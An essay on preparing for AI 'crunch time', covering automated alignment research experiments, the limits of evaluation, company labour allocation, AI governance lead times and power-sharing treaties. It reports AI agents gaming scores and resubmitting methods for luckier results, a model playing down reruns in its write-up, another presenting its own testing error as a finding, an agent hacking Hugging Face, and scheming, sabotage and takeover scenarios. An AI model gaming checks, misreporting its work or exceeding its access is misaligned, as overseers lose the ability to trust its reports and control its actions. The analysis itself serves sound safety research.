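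Benchmarks alone probably won't lead anyone to raise the alarm, because models reach the top score, researchers build a harder test, and no particular score means that a system is dangerous. The problem may be getting worse. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Cotra considers an observed increase in the pace of a company's discoveries the clearest signal, but it comes very late. METR's assessment of Anthropic provided some evidence of this kind.

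The AI systems need preparation too. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI also tends to be much better at tasks when people have deliberately worked to make it good at them, by building the right tools and solving the problems with training. If nobody does this for alignment research in advance, doing it later will use up part of a window that may be very short.

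### Anthropic's two experiments

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, reports a test of whether AI can already do some of this research. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans and the strong one for a future system that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

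(*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's performance, *S* is the strong model's performance after learning from it, and *C* is the best performance the strong model could reach. A score of 0 means the strong model is only as good as its teacher, and 1 means it reached its best possible performance despite the teacher's flaws.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each copy had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a server that scored its ideas, and a vague suggestion about where to start. Together they worked for 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

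The agents did best when they had different starting points and freedom to choose how to work. Without different starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as much as the humans. They did much worse when they had to follow a prescribed sequence of steps.

The comparison with humans somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. A bigger problem is that the agents' methods, which they developed on chat tasks, only partly carried over to other settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and their second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that this may be because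 it used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea, but it also says that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten alignment failures. Each team worked on a small open model that showed the failure. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

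The score combined three to five public benchmarks in such a way that a method got zero if it failed to improve any one of them. A monitor blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The best methods closed the following shares of the gap between the original model and a perfect score:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
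| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
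| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The results didn't generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several.

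Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.

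The check for damage to the model's general abilities reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The methods therefore passed even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The test most relevant to crunch time used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

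This goes well beyond the April result on Sonnet 4. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit used for the final score. A good result is therefore weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

Agents in both experiments tried to cheat. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. In August, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

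Chen and colleagues later retitled the paper, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark for it. Some serious failures may also appear only when an agent works for days, which would make research on them far slower. A team of five that tries 150 methods in 48 hours could try only five in that time if each test took two days. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, even if AI did all the work on both.

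### How AI does on whole research projects

In Anthropic's experiments, the agents had benchmarks that set their goal and measured their success. Epoch AI has tested models on work where they have to set more of their own goals and judge more of their own results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique. They compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

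Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out research ideas, not just thinking of them.

Epoch also tests models on its staff's everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. They did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

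In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a worrying trait in systems meant to review each other's research.

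An 82% score doesn't mean that AI saves 82% of the labour, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. During crunch time there could be thousands of AI researchers for every human able to do that. Based on its April experiment, Anthropic similarly suggested that cheap trial and error could make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and that evaluating results could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

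But these tests only show what AI systems could do at the time, and the field is moving fast. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The best score rose 17 points from October to November.

### Checking work that has no score

Carlsmith's account of evaluation helps explain why the same family of models did so well in one setting and so poorly in another. In what he calls "number go up" research, a clear measure shows whether the work has succeeded. His examples include improving weak-to-strong supervision and reducing reward hacking and sycophancy, and Anthropic's agents did very similar work. In ordinary science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They have a good record of making these judgments because they can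 run further experiments and check the mathematics. Epoch's tests are closer to ordinary science.

Conceptual research has neither check. People think and argue about a question but never get to see the answer. Philosophy and futurism are like this, and so are some parts of alignment, such as identifying new threats or developing a strategy for systems that don't exist yet. Experts still disagree about which existing work is good.

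Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if people can't test it before they have to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because it made testable predictions. The category can shrink over time. Deception by AI systems used to be a subject for theory, but researchers can now study it in real models.

He therefore recommends automating experimental alignment research first and using it to make conceptual work easier to check. Thousands of automated experimenters could test methods of scalable oversight, study how models behave in situations unlike their training, and improve tools for looking inside models. Those tools matter because people usually judge research partly by who produced it, and they usually have good reason to think a human colleague was trying to get things right. They would need similar evidence about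 an AI system before relying on arguments they couldn't fully check.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no system was trying to deceive anyone. Training on feedback from human reviewers removes the mistakes they catch but leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may not look like human errors, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate.

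AI systems that share training data and design may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of serious errors. About 0.03% of these errors get past all five if the reviewers miss errors independently, but 20% do if the reviewers are copies of one model that all miss the same errors.

This most weakens the part of Carlsmith's proposal in which automated experimenters improve the methods for judging conceptual work. They can measure how well an oversight method does on questions with known answers, but somebody still has to decide whether the result applies to questions whose answers are unknown. Carlsmith accepts that this is uncertain, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major untestable advances, even if aligning a superintelligence later requires some.

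The problem is worse if the systems are scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing power of their own. They might then sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith would first look for another plan. If people had to use such systems anyway, he would use them only for work with very strong checks on the output, and only until people found a way to rule out scheming.

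### The case against relying on late work

In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that some safety work, such as checking the source code for bugs, has to wait until people are building AGI. He expects researchers at that stage to know more, but he doesn't think this justifies moving resources there from present research. He argues that they will also be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy their system soon, somebody less careful probably will.

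Extra labour won't get safety research done in time if the work is serial, as Byrnes expects conceptual research to be. Its conclusions could then take years to spread. Safety might also depend on complex tools that need time to build and test. A field that expands suddenly also has to hire people with little relevant knowledge.

Researchers who start late may also be unable to change course. A team might see its system deceiving people without knowing how to stop it. The team might apply a patch that only makes the deception harder to detect, or discover that the whole approach is unsafe when there is no time to start again. Hints about safety are more useful while developers are still choosing between approaches, because once one approach is close to success, the others can't catch up.

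Some of these points are weaker if the extra workers are AI systems. A company doesn't have to train each copy of a model separately, and Anthropic's agents built on each other's results within hours. But faster research won't make governments and rival companies accept an unwelcome conclusion, and some safety tools may need years of testing. Those are good reasons to start both the persuasion and the testing early.

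Another reply is that alignment research needs capable systems to study. One commenter on Byrnes's post, who largely agreed with him, thought that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment research would eventually have stalled. This is a good reason to save some experiments for later, but not to hurry towards AGI so that safety research can begin in earnest. Byrnes compares hurrying for that reason to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years. Researchers can do what is possible now and leave the rest until more capable systems exist.

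He also supports planning for both periods, and Cotra too wants people to start slow work early, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ more over how much to expect from the final period. The 2026 experiments favour Cotra's view for failures that people can measure, but they give much less reason to expect AI to supply missing concepts in time.

### Whether companies will redirect the labour

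Even AI systems that are excellent researchers won't help if companies use them for something else. As of October 2025, no leading company had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour to safety work during crunch time. Cotra thinks the competitive pressure to keep improving capabilities could be irresistible.

Present behaviour supports the worry that AI companies will assign too few of their AI systems to safety research. These companies already employ many human researchers, and only a small minority of them work on safety. A company that thinks this is the right division for its human staff may well choose the same division for AI systems that can do the same work. It may say that it can't slow down because a rival is only a few months behind, and this will still be true at every later stage.

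Companies could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and they will change their priorities when the danger is close. That policy is coherent, but outsiders can't tell it from an empty promise. A company could make it more credible by moving some of its staff and computing power to safety now.

A more optimistic reply is that companies may not need to change the share of research labour they devote to safety. Suppose a company devotes 5% both now and during crunch time. If AI makes all research ten times faster, two years of safety work and two years of capabilities work each take ten weeks, so safety research keeps pace as well as it does today. It could even gain ground if a shortage of computing power slows capabilities research more, but it would fall behind if the serious failures take days to observe, as Chen and colleagues fear. Keeping pace is also enough only if the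 present balance between safety and capabilities research is adequate.

Redirecting labour to safety research might slow a company's progress less than it fears. In the simple model that Cotra used to interpret METR's figures, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. If a company raises the share of labour spent on safety from 5% to 50%, safety research gets ten times as much labour. Capabilities research keeps 53% (50/95) of its labour, so progress in algorithms falls to 73% (√0.53) of its previous pace. A company three months ahead of a rival that redirected nothing would stay ahead for about 11 months, roughly as long as Cotra's window.

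This is a best case because it assumes that safety work takes no computing power from capabilities experiments, although automated researchers need plenty for their own experiments. It also leaves out a feedback loop, in which a company that improves its models more slowly would soon have weaker AI researchers than its rival and so would lose its lead sooner.

A promise about labour alone would also be easy to evade. Scalable oversight makes products more useful, so companies could count a lot of ordinary product work as alignment. A useful commitment would have to cover computing power as well as labour, and specify what kinds of research qualify.

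The number of leading companies also matters. Another commenter on Byrnes's post imagined three leading companies, one of which works mainly on safety, so that about a third of automated research would go to safety. If five more companies with little interest in safety caught up, the share would fall to about an eighth. The commenter offered this as a possible reason to want crunch time sooner, but admitted that it relied on many assumptions. The argument depends most on the safety-focused company continuing to put safety first when competitive pressure is greatest.

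Carlsmith says he has no clever answer to the danger that companies will invest too little or run out of time. He thinks they have to do the work and make the time, and that restraint on capabilities stays extremely important even if automation succeeds. If the company in the example had a lead of one month instead of three, redirecting half its labour would use up that lead in under four months. It could keep this up for a full year only if its rivals slowed down as well.

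## Governance: lead times, openings and decisions that cannot be delegated

One company can't make its rivals hold back, but a law or a treaty might. Laws and treaties are harder to speed up with AI than research is. A researcher with a hundred AI assistants may finish in months what would have taken her years, but a government with a hundred AI lawyers still has to win votes, give companies time to comply and set up an office to check that they do. Most of these steps have to happen one after another, so extra labour shortens the process only a little.

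Timing also matters to governance in ways that have no real counterpart in research. A good research result found early is still available when people need it, but political support for a law can appear within days of an accident and be gone by the next election. Rivals will sign an agreement only while each expects to gain from it, which may stop being true once one is clearly ahead. Some measures therefore become impossible after a certain point, however much help is available later.

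### How long laws and treaties take

The EU took five years and three months to go from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The member states agreed their position 19 months later and reached a deal with the European Parliament 12 months after that. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the obligations for general-purpose models began a year later, and that the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

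Other parts of the Act are taking longer. Rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and policing were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay largely to late technical standards and missing guidance. The code of practice for general-purpose models came out ten weeks late. Almost a year after the deadline for member states to name their national supervisors, only a minority had told the Commission whom to contact.

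California moved much faster. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, dates the start of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to 7 January 2025. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September and it took effect on 1 January 2026, so the whole process took just under a year. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* shows that he added the main transparency rules for the largest AI companies only on 9 July 2025, less than six months before they applied.

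But a year understates how long the law took. Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, began in February 2024 and ended in a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom then convened an expert group, and SB 53 implements its recommendations. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". Counting from SB 1047, California took almost two years to get a weaker law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the choices the state still faced in November 2026 about how to implement it.

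Treaties are usually slower. Governments began talks on protecting the ozone layer in 1982, signed a framework convention in 1985 and adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect on 1 January 1989, seven years after the talks began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took more than eleven years. Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, countries began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. Even then, inspectors looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, governments took another six years to agree on stronger inspection rules.

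These figures also depend on the starting date used. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took under five years, measured from the first American draft in 1965. Negotiating the text of the Montreal Protocol took only nine months because the framework convention already existed.

Executive orders are quick but easy to undo. President Biden's order of October 2023 led to a proposed rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report regularly to the government on their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

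| Instrument | Example | Time to take effect | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A developer's own safety rules | Days or weeks | The company changes its mind |
| Executive order | US order on AI, 2023 | Immediate, but detailed rules take a year or more | The next president revokes it |
| State law | SB 53 | 1 year | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |
| National or EU law | EU AI Act | 3.3 years, or 5.3 to enforcement | An amending law |
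| Treaty with self-reporting | Montreal Protocol | 7 years | Countries withdraw |
| Treaty with inspections | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 11 years | Countries withdraw |

The faster instruments can make the slower ones easier to adopt. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks much like those they were already writing voluntarily, which is probably one reason it passed so quickly. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

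An arrival distribution turns these lead times into chances of being ready. A process that starts now and takes two years will finish around the end of the current US presidential term, and one that takes six years will finish around the end of the next. By Kokotajlo's probabilities from March 2026, the two-year process had a 72% chance of finishing before AI matched top experts at virtually everything, and the six-year process had a 37% chance. A treaty at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had less than 24%. He has moved his forecasts earlier since then, so all three figures would now be lower. (A late treaty could still be worth having, but it would have to govern a world in which AI had already changed who holds power.)

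### The Collingridge dilemma

Long lead times are a reason to start early, but early rules are often bad ones. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, and Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies it to AI. A new technology would be easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are obvious, controlling it has become slow and expensive.

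The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how the authorities worried that passengers on early steam trains would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The AI Act nearly had the same problem. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

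SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the threshold more or less obsolete. That seems a little strong, since the law would still have covered the most expensive American models. But it would have missed cheaper models with similar abilities, and changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

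In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that it didn't apply. Newsom had rejected Wiener's broader bill before signing the narrower SB 53, so the gap may have resulted as much from politics as from ignorance.

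On the other side of the dilemma, every year adds to the number of businesses and customers that a strict new rule would disrupt. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. The largest cloud companies were expecting to invest about $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the AI Act.

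### Policy windows

The politics of control can become easier for a time, though. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which a problem has people's attention, a solution is available and politicians want to act. Accidents often open these windows. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could make international rules possible where foresight has failed, if governments have prepared.

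Chernobyl shows how much preparation can matter. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted conventions on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and on helping each other afterwards. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency already had. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations was much more contentious and didn't take effect until 1996.

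Chatham House gives a similar example from the Montreal Protocol. American negotiators had drafted an amendment to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases, years before it had political support. When support came in 2016, countries could agree on the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly. For a draft AI agreement to be useful, its main obligations would be settled in advance, its other parts would be modular so that negotiators could fit them to the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce it. Governments could also pass emergency powers that take effect only when a defined trigger occurs.

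This work can't wait, even though an AI system could draft a treaty in minutes, because learning what other governments would accept is harder than writing the text. Before Kigali, officials spent years trying out positions in informal talks, so they knew what the others would accept. An AI system can't give governments that familiarity after a crisis has started, or at least not as quickly. Chatham House studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that attempts to build expertise and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail.

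There may be fewer windows than this strategy assumes. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a wake-up call becomes less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress. Depending on a crisis is also dangerous, because the first AI disaster might be too small to change anyone's mind or too large to recover from. In a fast takeoff, only weeks might separate the two.

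The Hugging Face hack is a partial test. It happened days before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks after they began, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Those requests weren't necessarily about the hack, but by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and Brussels was considering a global AI deal (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Europe could act within months because it had started five years earlier. California had much less legal basis to act, since its law didn't cover the hack.

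### Agreements that are possible only beforehand

Holding a draft until a window opens works only if the window can still open later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that some opportunities will close for good. This is a response to the argument that only alignment needs work now because aligned AI can handle the rest, which is also made against research on s-risks.

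MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology would speed up far more than people would, so a better comparison might be a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

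Much work can wait until AI is more capable. There is little point in searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Nobody else could then use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control that system too.

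Other problems will arise late but have to be addressed early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and the last big one has lasted almost 60 years without much change. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion will mostly be those who were in charge when it started. Machine-learning researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for the reckless ones, but will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

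Their most distinctive example is a power-sharing deal in which the United States and China agree that whichever gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might sign while the result is uncertain, because it values a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to sign. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty about one's own future position a "veil of ignorance".

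A small calculation shows when the opportunity would close. Let *p* be a country's own estimate of its chance of winning and *s* the share that the loser would get. If *u*(*x*) is how much the country values a share *x*, with *u*(0) = 0, it gains from the deal when

*p* × *u*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*s*) > *p* × *u*(1)

If *s* is 20% and value rises with the square root of the share, so that the first part of the world's resources matters much more than the last, the country should sign as long as it puts its chance of winning below about 81%. The deal becomes impossible once one side is confident enough, which may be long before anyone has superintelligence. Rivals who are both overconfident could miss the opportunity entirely.

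Taylor's estimates of each country's chance of a decisive advantage give a rough indication of which deals would benefit both countries. In her 2027 scenario, the United States wins in 89% of the cases that have a winner (85/95). At those odds it would not gain from a 20% deal, though it would still gain slightly from one that left the loser 5%. In her 2035 scenario, the American share is 65% (55/85), and both countries should want the 20% deal. So if transformative AI arrives early, the countries may have less time to bargain and fewer deals that both would accept.

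Whether both sides gain from the deal depends heavily on what countries want. A leader who cares mostly about dominance seems likely to value each extra share of power as much as the last. A government with that view gains from the deal only if its chance of winning is below 50%. If two rivals' estimates are consistent, their chances can't both be below 50%, so the deal can't benefit both. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument works better for goods such as health and income, because the losing side's 20% could still make its people very rich.

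Enforcement is a harder problem, because the winner must keep its promise when it no longer has to. MacAskill and Moorhouse call credible commitments "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help, for instance by controlling each country's automated forces so that they verifiably can't break the treaty. But AI capable of this may not arrive until the likely winner is clear. Today's rivals are also far from signing anything so intrusive. Chatham House thinks China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, while the United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty.

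The domestic version looks more realistic. A legislature can limit the use of AI to seize power without a foreign rival's consent, and such limits don't depend on technology that nobody has built yet. Almost everyone in a democracy would now agree that no small group should be able to use AI to take over the government. But once it becomes clear who stands to gain that power, those people will resist limits on it and may be strong enough to block them.

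### Objections to acting early

The persistence that makes early rules attractive also prolongs the harm from early mistakes. If the next space treaty lasts 60 years, its errors will last as long. Winter and Bullock add that regulation is harder to change than people expect. The AI Act lets officials update many details, but legislators fixed its focus on models instead of the companies that make them. It is now often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own obligations.

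MacAskill and Moorhouse partly avoid this by favouring temporary or conditional rules. A limit on claiming resources in space, for example, might begin only once an intelligence explosion has started or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules help more when the date is unknown than when people have misunderstood the problem, as the railway authorities did. The objection is therefore strongest against technical rules, such as a training-cost threshold. It is weaker against rules about who may hold power, because legislators can require that more than one person control a future system without knowing how it works.

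A different objection is that AI could speed up institutions as well as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways this might happen. AI negotiators could exchange secrets, report only the deal they reached and forget the rest. AI advisers could predict the effects of a policy and draft better rules. If these tools arrive early enough, legislatures might do in weeks what used to take years.

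The history of the EU's AI Act suggests a limit to how much AI could speed up regulation. Of the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, 39 came before the Act was in force and 24 after. If AI had made the first stage ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the whole process would still have taken 28 months. Governments can shorten the second stage, and a California law took effect only three months after it was signed. But standards bodies, supervisors and companies need some of that time to prepare, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules because these groups weren't ready.

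Legislators can also move quickly without AI when they are amending an existing law. The EU took about nine months to turn its proposed amendments to the AI Act into law. Most of the important changes postponed or softened obligations, which may be easier than adding them. Still, the episode suggests that a flawed early law can be useful because it gives legislators something to amend.

Governments also have to be able to use AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement and security rules takes time, and so does persuading ministers to trust advice they don't like. So even someone who expects AI to make government much faster has a reason to start some of this work now.

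The last objection is that the paper mostly considers what happens if people manage to align superintelligence, which they may not. A deal between two governments is worthless if neither ends up in control. By Taylor and MacAskill's formula, the value of working on such a deal falls in proportion to the risk of AI takeover, so if takeover is likely, most people should work on preventing it first.

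The two problems can also affect each other. A credible promise to share power would give a trailing country less reason to cut corners on safety, which would raise the chance of avoiding takeover. But some preparations for a good future could lower that chance. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people might start the intelligence explosion earlier to make it less abrupt, which would be a bad idea if alignment research needs the time.

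### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. This approach, which they call "radical optionality", would let governments start early without writing detailed rules that might turn out wrong. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its dangers will be, that the technology will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for this takes years.

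Most of the proposals concern information and people. Developers would report on their most advanced models, and auditors would check the reports. Employees could warn the government about serious dangers even if no one had broken the law (SB 53 protects only staff responsible for handling catastrophic risks). Agencies would test models themselves, pay enough to attract experts and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Legislatures would leave technical definitions to agencies, which can revise them without a new law.

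A made-up example shows when preparing now and writing the rule later is better than writing it immediately. Suppose a rule written now has a 40% chance of suiting the danger that eventually appears. A rule written after the danger is visible has a 90% chance of suiting it, but without preparation it has only a 30% chance of taking effect in time, so it works 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). If preparation raises the chance of being in time to 60%, the late rule works 54% of the time. Preparing and waiting is then the best option, and waiting without preparing is the worst. The late rule is better than the early one whenever its chance of being in time is above 44% (0.4/0.9).

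Europe has tested part of this approach. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office already received information from developers and held regular talks with them about compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the office's current powers, which include demanding access to models, fining companies up to 3% of global turnover and having models withdrawn. But the office may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Stan puts the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In March, Kokotajlo gave the same year as his median for AI that matches top experts.

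The main weakness of this strategy, for anyone who expects transformative AI soon, is that capacity may also arrive too late if it takes years to build. A government that expected transformative AI within a year would have to work with the powers and people it already had. Winter and Bullock accept that strong regulation could become necessary once transformative AI is imminent, but they don't specify who should decide that this point has come. The disagreements over METR's evidence suggest that officials wouldn't agree quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose settling on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

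Governments can also abuse their capacity. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. A government might also need that kind of power in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock prefer measures that make governments better informed without making them much more dangerous, such as skilled testing of models.

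Preserving options also means not closing them by accident. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a larger bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have been slow to replace the state laws or lift the ban. Winter and Bullock want Congress to decide on federal rules first and then override conflicting state laws. Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, makes a similar case for adaptable institutions in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*.

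Keeping options open can't replace the agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, however. Waiting improves technical rules because it reveals what the dangers are, but it also reveals who is winning, which removes the reason to share power. A power-sharing deal is useful because it takes options away from the eventual winner. Governments could therefore let an agency set thresholds and tests and revise them every year, but legislate now on who may control AI and for what. Winter and Bullock themselves propose one such law, which would prohibit officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

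## Slowing down: when extra time is worth most

Most plans for research and legislation take the arrival date of transformative AI as given, but people can also try to change it. If a treaty would take six years and transformative AI is three years away, they can look for a treaty that takes less time or try to slow AI down. A one-month delay postpones superintelligence by the same amount whether it happens now or just before superintelligence arrives, but one of those months may be worth much more than the other because people would have different tools and knowledge to use in it.

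### What a month buys early and late

Research generally gains more from an extra month shortly before transformative AI than from one earlier on, because researchers will have stronger models and a clearer view of the dangers. The same reasons favour deferring research. *Slowing AI*, a forum post about crunch time, adds that governments are more likely to be trying to act by then.

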